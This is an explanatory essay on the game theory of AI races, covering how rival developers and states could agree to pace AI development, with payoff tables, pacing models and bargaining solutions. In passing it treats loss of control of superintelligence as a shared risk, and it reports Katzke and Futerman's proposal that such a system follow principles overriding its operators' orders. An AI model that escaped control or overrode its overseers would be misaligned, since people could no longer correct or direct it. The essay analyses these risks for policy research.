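# How rival developers and states could bargain over the development of powerful AI, and what makes agreements hold

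## What there is to negotiate, and between whom

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Both countries' governments treat progress towards AGI as a matter of national power. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. The first developer to build AGI could gain markets, military strength and great influence over the rules that others follow.

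Racing, or developing AI as fast as possible, also creates risks that do not fall on the fastest developer alone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers for a country that races: a rival may overtake it, the contest may set off a war, and people may lose control of the AI itself. Loss of control would hurt winner and loser alike, so rivals who agree on little else may both prefer joint restraint to racing. The main alternative to racing is pacing, which means deliberately holding development to a rate that safety work can match.

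### The parties and the items on the table

A frontier developer is a company or state project able to build the most capable AI systems of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers and engineers, but they answer to the same courts, which makes promises among them easier to enforce. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing AI development, and the heads of several rivals soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from those calls and ask when profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

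This is harder when the developers are in different countries. Critics of a moratorium cite Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). An American company that slowed down would have little legal means of making Alibaba do the same.

States have no court above them. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Yet Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not so far appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American decision to race could provoke the race it assumes is already under way.

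These contests overlap. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes simultaneous races among states, firms and researchers, then simplifies by assuming that each country steers its own companies. That is a large assumption, because a treaty between Washington and Beijing would be only as effective as each government's control over its developers. A pact among American companies would leave Chinese ones free to carry on.

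Speed is the obvious thing to bargain over. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm can change its speed at any moment, anywhere from a full stop to top speed. In practice, a developer might slow down by training smaller systems or buying less compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI).

Safety effort is a separate item to negotiate. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield say it includes testing during development, studying social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a project that falls short. They add that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing in research.

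Developers could also agree on when to release a model. That alone restrains them little, because a company can keep improving a system in-house, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when rivals see each other's capabilities only after a lag. So openness to inspection also becomes something to negotiate, and it is risky because an inspector who can confirm compliance may also learn commercial or military secrets.

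Rivals could also agree to share revenue, technology or access to the finished system, so that losing the race would hurt them less, or they could build the system together. OpenAI pledged in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project with the right values came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Partners in a joint project would have to decide whose instructions the system follows and which it refuses. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would gain unprecedented power inside their own country, and argue that the system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' orders. The partners would have to agree on those principles as well as on who pays.

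A long agenda helps because the parties can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. A developer that is behind might accept inspection in return for computing power. This is a side payment, which means money, technology, computing power or market access given in return for restraint. Side payments can persuade a party to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse.

### Two games that look alike

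Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, goes back to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at RAND had two colleagues play a simple game a hundred times. Albert Tucker later supplied the story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both confess.

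Suppose two equally capable frontier developers, Alder and Birch, each choose once whether to pace or race. The game's structure comes from Abraham and colleagues, but the numbers are illustrative. Finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second is worth 20. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of finishing first and expects 60. If only one races, it has a three-in-four chance of finishing first and expects 80, while the other expects 40. If either races, both also face possible harm from accidents, misuse or loss of control. Suppose first that this harm lowers each developer's expected payoff by 10. Each cell lists Alder's payoff first.

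| Prisoner's dilemma (cost 10) | Birch paces | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder paces** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Alder races** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If Birch paces, Alder gets 70 by racing and 60 by pacing. If Birch races, Alder gets 50 by racing and 30 by pacing. Racing is better for Alder either way, and Birch faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 50 each, though each would have gotten 60 if both had paced.

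Suppose instead that the shared cost is 40, and change nothing else.

| Stag hunt (cost 40) | Birch paces | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder paces** | 60, 60 | 0, 40 |
| **Alder races** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game, after two hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. If Birch paces, Alder now prefers to pace as well (60 against 40). If Birch races, Alder still prefers to race (20 against 0). Neither developer wants to race if the other paces, but each may worry that the other will race.

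Abraham and colleagues give the dividing line. Write *A* for the value of finishing first, *B* for finishing second, *c* for the shared cost, and *x* for the chance that a developer wins while pacing against a racer. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a stag hunt if the left side is smaller. For Alder and Birch the left side is 0.25 × 80, or 20. Sharing the benefits works on the same inequality as fear of disaster does: if the loser's prize rises from 20 to 70, the left side falls to 7.5, and even a cost of 10 is enough for a stag hunt.

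*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) separates two motives for defecting, which here means racing. Greed is the gain from racing when the rival paces, and fear is the loss a developer avoids by racing when the rival races. Greed falls from 10 in the first table to minus 20 in the second, while fear stays at 20. Raising the shared damage from racing therefore removes greed as a motive but doesn't change fear, at least in this model, where one racer does as much damage as two.

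What an agreement has to do depends on which game the AI race resembles. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has to change the payoffs. Trust doesn't help, because a developer certain of its rival's restraint would gain even more by racing. In a stag hunt, it is enough for each developer to be confident that the other will pace. With the second table's numbers, Alder should pace once it thinks Birch is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. At a shared cost of 100, the threshold drops to 20 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still support a deal. Askell and colleagues add that whatever would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse.

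Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the case for racing usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma, and then dispute it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a few months' lead could be permanent and breaking out of the agreement would be easy. Katzke and Futerman reply from the same premise. If superintelligence could overpower a nuclear state, then a developer that lost control of it, or provoked a rival to attack before it was finished, might not survive. A rational state would therefore prefer that nobody build it.

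A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, models the race as a stag hunt when the chance of disaster is high enough. In its model, the threshold is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50 per cent if disaster is only as bad as victory is good. Nobody has measured these quantities, and much of the disagreement over which game applies is about their values.

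The two tables don't cover every case. Roussel and colleagues model a race in which one state is ahead, and find that both states may prefer to pause whatever the other does, or that the leader may pause while the laggard gambles on overtaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms adjust their speed continuously, the only outcome is racing when risk is low and pacing when risk is high, and either can occur in between. Different issues under negotiation may also be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt.

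The tables also assume that both sides see the same danger. Suppose Alder puts the shared cost at 40 and Birch puts it at 10. Birch will race whatever Alder does. Alder, knowing this, races too, though by its own estimate each would prefer mutual pacing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this asymmetric variant, in which one player's temptation to defect is enough to leave both worse off. One side's belief that AI is dangerous therefore does little for an agreement until its rival believes it too, and the first side knows that the rival does.

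### The vocabulary of a deal

A set of strategies is an *equilibrium* if no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. The first table has one equilibrium, in which both parties race. The second has two, one in which both race and a better one in which both pace. If both are racing, they can reach the better equilibrium only by switching together.

The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if talks fail. Here that is usually the expected result of the race, which is 20 each in the second table. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, such as the move from 20 each to 60 each.

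The *range of possible deals* contains every feasible agreement that both sides prefer to the disagreement point. If Alder and Birch can transfer value between them, mutual pacing gives them 120 in total, compared with 40 from the race. Askell and colleagues call the extra 80 the cooperation surplus. Alder could end up with anything between 20 and 100 and both would still gain, so they can know that a deal exists and still know very little about its terms. In practice, value is also harder to transfer than in this example, because money can compensate a company for lost sales but is a poor substitute for a state's security.

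A lead can make one side refuse an agreement that treats both equally. Suppose the cost is again 10, and Alder is far enough ahead to win three times in four when both race. The race is then worth 70 to Alder and 30 to Birch. An agreement that let Birch catch up would give each 60, so Alder would refuse it. But the total is still larger under the agreement, 120 against 100, so both do better than by racing if Birch gives Alder more than 10 but less than 30. Askell and colleagues make the general point that redistribution can make cooperation possible where equal treatment would fail.

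Birch would still have to believe that Alder will keep its word. A *credible commitment* is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe its maker will carry out. In the first table, a bare promise to pace is not credible, because a developer gains 10 more by racing than by pacing when its rival paces. Suppose a court fines any developer that races. A fine of 15 removes the greed but only some of the fear, which turns the game into a stag hunt. A fine of 25 makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does.

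Companies could conceivably have a court enforce their agreements, but states have to rely on inspections and on each other's reactions. Public pledges are the easiest substitute, but Katzke and Futerman rate them as relatively weak because breaking one mainly damages reputation. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival project is weaker still because it depends on a judgement about whether the rival has the right values.

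### Where the research came from

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of the AI race in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). In their model, competing teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. Askell and colleagues applied the problem to real companies and asked why drug makers, for example, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answered that regulation, liability and customers penalize drug makers for their failures, and that all three pressures are weaker for AI companies.

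They then list five things that favour cooperation, each with a place in the first table. The parties may trust each other more. They may gain more if both pace (the 60s), or less if both race (the 50s). A party that paces alone may lose less (the 30), or one that races alone may gain less (the 70). They suggest that companies correct mistaken beliefs about each other's interests, work together on research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those who keep to safety standards.

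Clifton's research agenda, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2020, mainly concerns AI systems that might one day bargain, threaten or fight, though it also covers people with powerful AI tools. Its contribution on developers and states was the political science of war, which studies why rational parties sometimes choose a damaging fight instead of a settlement that both would prefer.

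Later that year, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field devoted to situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. They organised it around four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They also warned that some of these are close to the capacity for coercion. A party that can commit to keeping a promise, for example, can usually use the same ability to make a threat binding.

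In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) worked on the underlying theory, including disarmament in small steps, where each side takes a step only after verifying the other's last one. Since late 2024 much of the modelling has shifted to states. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, Root (2026) adds shared existential risks to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

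Any agreement between Alder and Birch would have to meet five requirements. First, the two must find a pace, a testing rule or a joint project that both prefer to the race. Second, they must divide the gains from it in a way that the leader will accept and the laggard can bear. Third, the agreement must bind them, so that neither can abandon it once the other has slowed down. Fourth, each must be able to show that it is complying without revealing its secrets. Fifth, the agreement must deter cheating, which in the first table means cutting the reward for racing alone by at least 10.

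## When rivals would rather slow down together than race

The payoffs of Alder and Birch were only illustrations. Economists and political scientists have tried to derive such payoffs from more basic quantities, such as the speed of safety research and the harm that one developer's progress does to another. Their models show when both sides would prefer some deal to the race. Some also show when both sides would keep the deal without a court to enforce it.

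### Cutting corners to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the oldest and simplest model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the technical report behind their 2016 article. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. That team's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

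A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters more than corner-cutting.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, so that each has a one-in-*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The price is an extra risk *ε* of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. Gain and price balance at

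*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at total safety if this exceeds 1. Extra rivals lower *s* because a team that will probably lose is less likely to suffer from its own recklessness.

The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. With *μ* = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
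| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely. So does more knowledge of teams' capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is more likely to be a skilled team with no need to cut safety.

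In the first column, five teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.4 and expect a payoff of 0.08. If all five agreed on total safety, each would keep its one-in-five chance of winning and expect a payoff of 0.2, so every team would be better off. But each team could then gain by cutting its own safety a little, and because the teams choose only once, the others could not respond.

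Later work supports the worry about the number of rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the firms towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

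### Waiting until the technology is safe

Real developers can also wait and learn. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that advance through three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, from the second level up, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both states. At the third level the technology is safe, which gives states a reason to wait.

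In the best case, both states hold off deploying until one of them reaches the third level. Stafford and colleagues find that, for part of the model's range, this happens only if enmity, multiplied by the chance that a cautious early deployment ends the race, is no more than twice the chance that the deployment causes a disaster. Suppose such a deployment has a 20 per cent chance of ending the race, including a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Both states then wait only if enmity is 0.1 or less, meaning that losing the race is at most a tenth as bad as the disaster. Two serious rivals are unlikely to consider losing so much less bad than a disaster.

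The condition also implies that states are less willing to wait when the technology is safer. In one of the paper's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy at full power if doing so carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20 per cent, the leader can hold back too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall by leading both states to deploy at full power, an effect economists call risk compensation.

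A race is most dangerous when the laggard hates to lose and has a fair chance of winning if it gambles now on a version of AI it doesn't understand. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can compete with a version it understands, so a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Other countries could in principle reduce the risk by helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull further ahead. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating that as general advice and suggest reducing enmity instead, which never raises the risk in their model.

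In a deal between unequal states, the leader may need to offer the laggard something in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

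### A race against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the September 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, comes closest to the current debate about pacing. In its model, two firms adjust their speeds continuously between 0 (a full stop) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of all its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

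The firms face no risk while the more capable one stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time that a disaster ends all their profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold. If both firms pause above the threshold, they remain in danger until safety catches up.

Write *A* for a firm's own capability and *B* for its rival's. The firm earns profits at the rate

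exp(*αA* − *βB*)

where *α* is larger than *β* and both are positive. Each unit of its own progress therefore raises the firm's profits by a proportion set by *α*, and each unit of its rival's lowers them by a proportion set by *β*. The firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, their capabilities and the threshold all rise at speed *g*, and nobody faces any risk. Per unit of current profit, this is worth

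1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

If both race, profits grow faster but may end at any moment. That is worth

1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

where *λ* is the *effective hazard*. The true hazard may climb as the race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

Their main result divides the possibilities into three regions. The last column uses their example, in which *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2.

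| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing at all times | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that the firms get if both race. When the hazard is smaller than this, the firms do better if both race than if both pace, so they have no reason to make a deal. The upper cutoff is the growth that one firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. It is higher because a firm that slows alone also loses profit to its rival. The cutoffs differ by (1 − *g*)*β*, so the middle region exists only because each firm's progress takes profit from the other.

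In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle region. Joint pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.400, and joint racing is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345. Both firms would be 16 per cent better off if they both paced, but joint racing is also an equilibrium.

### Why one firm cannot get there alone

If the firms are level and one slows down, the other keeps pushing the frontier forward, so the hazard stays the same and the cautious firm earns less. A firm with a small lead can do a little better by slowing down, because it controls the frontier for a while. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader slows down until its rival draws level, and then both race. The leader gives up its whole lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

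The same leader would be willing to slow down if its rival would also go slowly after catching up. So the value of slowing down depends on what each firm expects the other to do later, as in the stag hunt.

The threat of renewed racing can give each firm the assurance it lacks. Suppose the hazard is a flat 0.9 above the threshold, which gives the same two values, and each firm paces until the other breaks away, after which both race forever. Each can see the other's speed, so a firm that breaks away gains no lead before its rival responds, and its value falls from 0.400 to 0.345. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium, so neither firm gains by slowing down alone once the race has resumed. For hazards that never exceed the upper cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent pacing can hold exactly when each firm values joint pacing at least as much as joint racing.

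That result depends on each firm seeing what its rival is doing. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed lag before a new capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly races during a lag of length *L* builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival can then race too, but cannot erase that lead.

With the flat hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time, a little over half the average time a race would last before disaster. If the hazard is 0.6, pacing is worth only slightly more than racing, and the longest lag falls to about 0.09. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing with any lag, but once there is a lag, joint racing remains possible at every level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms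 could gain by committing to reveal internal progress early, for example through outside evaluators working inside the company.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge is dangerous. But Armstrong's teams make a single choice after learning how close their rivals are, so they use what they learn to decide when to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, which allows them to punish a cheat. Sharing information about capabilities is therefore more likely to help when it comes with a continuing agreement.

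Faster safety research also helps in this model. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a flat hazard of 0.9 is well inside the top region. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn about a different case, in which safety research produces a partial fix that makes a dangerous deployment tempting.

Even so, the firms' interests are a poor guide to everyone else's. The firms count only their own lost profits, though a disaster might kill people with no stake in either firm. Patient firms facing modest risk can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Waiting may also lose the firms' support for a deal. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, a pause means a long wait without growth while the danger remains, and both firms may prefer to keep racing.

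### Whether to trust the rival to stop

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper from July, starts from this exchange and studies firms that cannot restart once they stop.

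If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where further progress isn't worth the risk even to a firm that expects its rival to stand still. If firms find out too slowly, one that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time, so racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium.

In the paper's next model, each firm suspects that the other is a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can backfire, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Even faster monitoring makes stopping at once stable again. A partial improvement in monitoring may therefore help less than its designers hope, at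 least when stopping is irreversible.

### The case for racing

People who want their country to race usually accept that AI is dangerous but think losing would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, trace this view to four beliefs: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will have a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), that national security depends on who controls it first, and that a rival is racing or soon will be.

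Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The investor Marc Andreessen put it more strongly: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". On this view, a pause that the rival exploits could leave the free world permanently subject to an authoritarian state. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes and disputes a passage in which Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful".

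Advocates also have reasons to think that speed does little harm to safety. Researchers may need highly capable systems in order to learn how to control them, and those systems may do much of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Delay would also postpone the benefits of aligned AGI, which could cure diseases and raise incomes. And if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months could become an enormous one.

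Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formal reason why fear of disaster might not slow such a race. If a rival is going to deploy AGI anyway, a state faces the same catastrophe whether it deploys first or second, so only the prize for winning affects its choice. States then deploy even when the expected value of doing so is negative. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", which widens as the catastrophe gets larger. Smaller disasters along the way don't stop the race either, since the winner still takes nearly everything.

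As with Alder and Birch, a higher shared cost doesn't reduce fear of a racing rival, but it can change the best reply to a rival that paces. Tan deliberately leaves out the case of a pacing rival by assuming that the opponent will accelerate once the race is under way. Tan contrasts this with the model of Abraham and colleagues, in which the parties choose before the race begins.

That makes Tan's result less general than it sounds. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can slow down at any date, and their rivals can respond. In the middle region, Tan's reasoning correctly describes the racing equilibrium, where no firm gains by slowing down alone, but it doesn't show that firms can't reach the pacing equilibrium.

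### The replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant the advocates' four beliefs at first and argue that racing is still a bad bet. Alignment would remove only one of several dangers. Someone could misuse an obedient AGI to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a war to stop AGI from being completed. Societies could also break down under rapid change, or gradually hand over control to AI. Laws, treaties and institutions might help, but they take time to develop, and a race leaves less time for that.

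They also reply that faster development harms safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping when a system fails them. This reply seems right, but it doesn't settle how much safety research depends on having more capable systems. If it depends on them heavily enough, a slowdown helps less than they suppose.

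They also question whether the leader would gain a decisive advantage. Dominating a nuclear-armed rival may take a very large lead, and leads are hard to keep. A well-resourced state could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre where it runs. Very rapid self-improvement might produce a large enough lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

Their payoff tables show that the case for restraint depends heavily on this last argument. In the advocates' version, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. The dangers of racing lower the value of mutual racing to 1, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Restraint becomes as good a reply to restraint as racing is only when doubts about a decisive advantage lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say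 that only the order of the numbers matters, but the order now contains a tie, which a slightly larger prize for racing alone would break. If the rival races, racing is still the better reply. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic and that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

Roussel and colleagues try to calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be. Two states each choose whether to pause or to race, and a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence. They base that figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The cost of losing control is a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds:

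| | A mutual pause becomes stable | Each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Loser keeps 30% of the prize** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| **Winner takes all, but who will win is less certain** | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt, in which each should favour a mutual pause but still race if its rival does. In all three cases, this applies to someone who thinks losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good.

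When one state is ahead, the cost of a disaster must be higher before both will agree to pause. If one state would win 73 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, the leader is willing to pause once that cost reaches 0.4, but in a winner-takes-all race the frustrated laggard described earlier holds out until it reaches 2.8. A lower risk of disaster also raises the threshold. If racing carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster, equal states will pause only once the cost reaches 2.9.

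Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. But the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates. Their evidence shows that more officials worry about AI, but it doesn't show that either government puts the cost above the threshold.

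### What the answers depend on

Roussel's model also makes a pause unusually attractive, because pausing removes the risk entirely and a state that pauses can still win the prize. A real moratorium would postpone the prize or give it up, so joining would be less attractive. Still, the model clarifies exactly where advocates and critics disagree, because a critic can reject its conclusion by naming a lower risk or a larger prize.

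The deeper disagreement is about how the race ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it doesn't end. A lead brings a firm higher profits but never lets it shut the other out, so there is always time to punish a firm that breaks away. For Tan, the first to deploy wins nearly everything and the second gets roughly nothing. If that is true, threatening to resume racing won't deter a developer that is about to finish, because its rival would have no time to carry out the threat.

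The advocates' belief in a decisive advantage therefore makes winning seem more valuable and weakens the main threat that could hold an agreement together. An agreement that relies on that threat is most likely to work while every developer is still far from such an advantage.

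## Dividing the gains from an agreement

Two developers who both prefer an agreement to a race can still want very different agreements. Suppose Alder leads Birch. If they race, Alder expects 30 and Birch expects 10. If they agree to pace, they will have 100 to divide. Both gain as long as Alder gets more than 30 and Birch more than 10, so Alder's share could be anything between 30 and 90.

Economists call this a bargaining problem. It consists of the feasible payoffs (here, every pair that adds up to 100 or less) and the disagreement point (here, 30 and 10). A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one of the feasible divisions.

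### Three rules for dividing 100

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950. Write *a* for Alder's payoff and *b* for Birch's. Nash's rule picks the division with the largest value of

(*a* − 30)(*b* − 10)

which is the product of the two gains over the race. The gains add up to 60, so the product is largest when each side gains 30. Alder gets 60 and Birch gets 40.

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky suggested looking at each side's best case. Alder could get at most 90 without making Birch worse off than in the race, and Birch could get at most 70. Their rule gives both sides the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

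(*a* − 30)/(90 − 30) = (*b* − 10)/(70 − 10)

The egalitarian rule makes the two gains equal, *a* − 30 = *b* − 10, and as large as possible. In this example, all three rules give *a* = 60 and *b* = 40.

They differ when there is a limit to how much one side can receive. Suppose Alder's government won't let Birch have the most advanced systems, and Alder has nothing else to offer that is worth as much to Birch. The table lists Alder's payoff first.

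| | No limit | Birch can get at most 45 | Birch can get at most 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 70, 30 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 60, 40 | 68, 32 | 75, 25 |
| **Equal gains** | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 50, 30 |

If Birch can take at most 30, Nash's rule gives Birch 30 and Alder the remaining 70. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Alder gains three times as much as Birch, because Alder's largest possible gain is still 60 while Birch's is now 20. The egalitarian rule gives each a gain of 20 and leaves the last 20 of the 100 unallocated. A common variant gives that remainder to Alder, which produces the same 70 and 30 split as Nash's rule.

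Nash proved that only his rule meets four conditions, or axioms. The parties waste none of the possible gains, and parties in identical positions get identical payoffs. The deal stays the same if one party measures its payoffs in different units, or if the parties lose options they would not have chosen anyway. Economists call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the last condition with a requirement that a party never lose when its options improve and the other side's best case stays the same. Nash's rule can violate this requirement. Under Nash's rule, limiting Birch to at most 45 makes no difference, because Birch was only going to get 40. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, Birch drops to 32 because the limit lowers its best case.

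The egalitarian rule fails the condition about units. If Alder counted its payoffs in units half as large, equal gains would leave it with the equivalent of 50 instead of 60. The rule therefore needs a common measure of value. Two companies can use money, but two states have no agreed way to compare one's security with the other's.

### Why patience is power

Nash's axioms describe a deal without explaining how self-interested negotiators would reach it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a simple procedure in which the parties take turns making offers until one accepts.

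While Alder and Birch talk, the race goes on, so they are bargaining over the extra 60. Suppose that each round of delay costs both sides a tenth of that extra value. Alder makes the first offer and wants to keep a share *x*. Birch could refuse and make its own offer in the next round, when it would be able to keep *x*. To Birch, that is worth 0.9*x* now, so Alder has to offer that much:

*x* = 1 − 0.9*x*

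This makes *x* about 0.53. Birch accepts the first offer, which gives Alder 61.6 and Birch 38.4. Alder gets a small advantage from making that offer, but the advantage shrinks as the rounds get shorter, and the split approaches Nash's 60 and 40.

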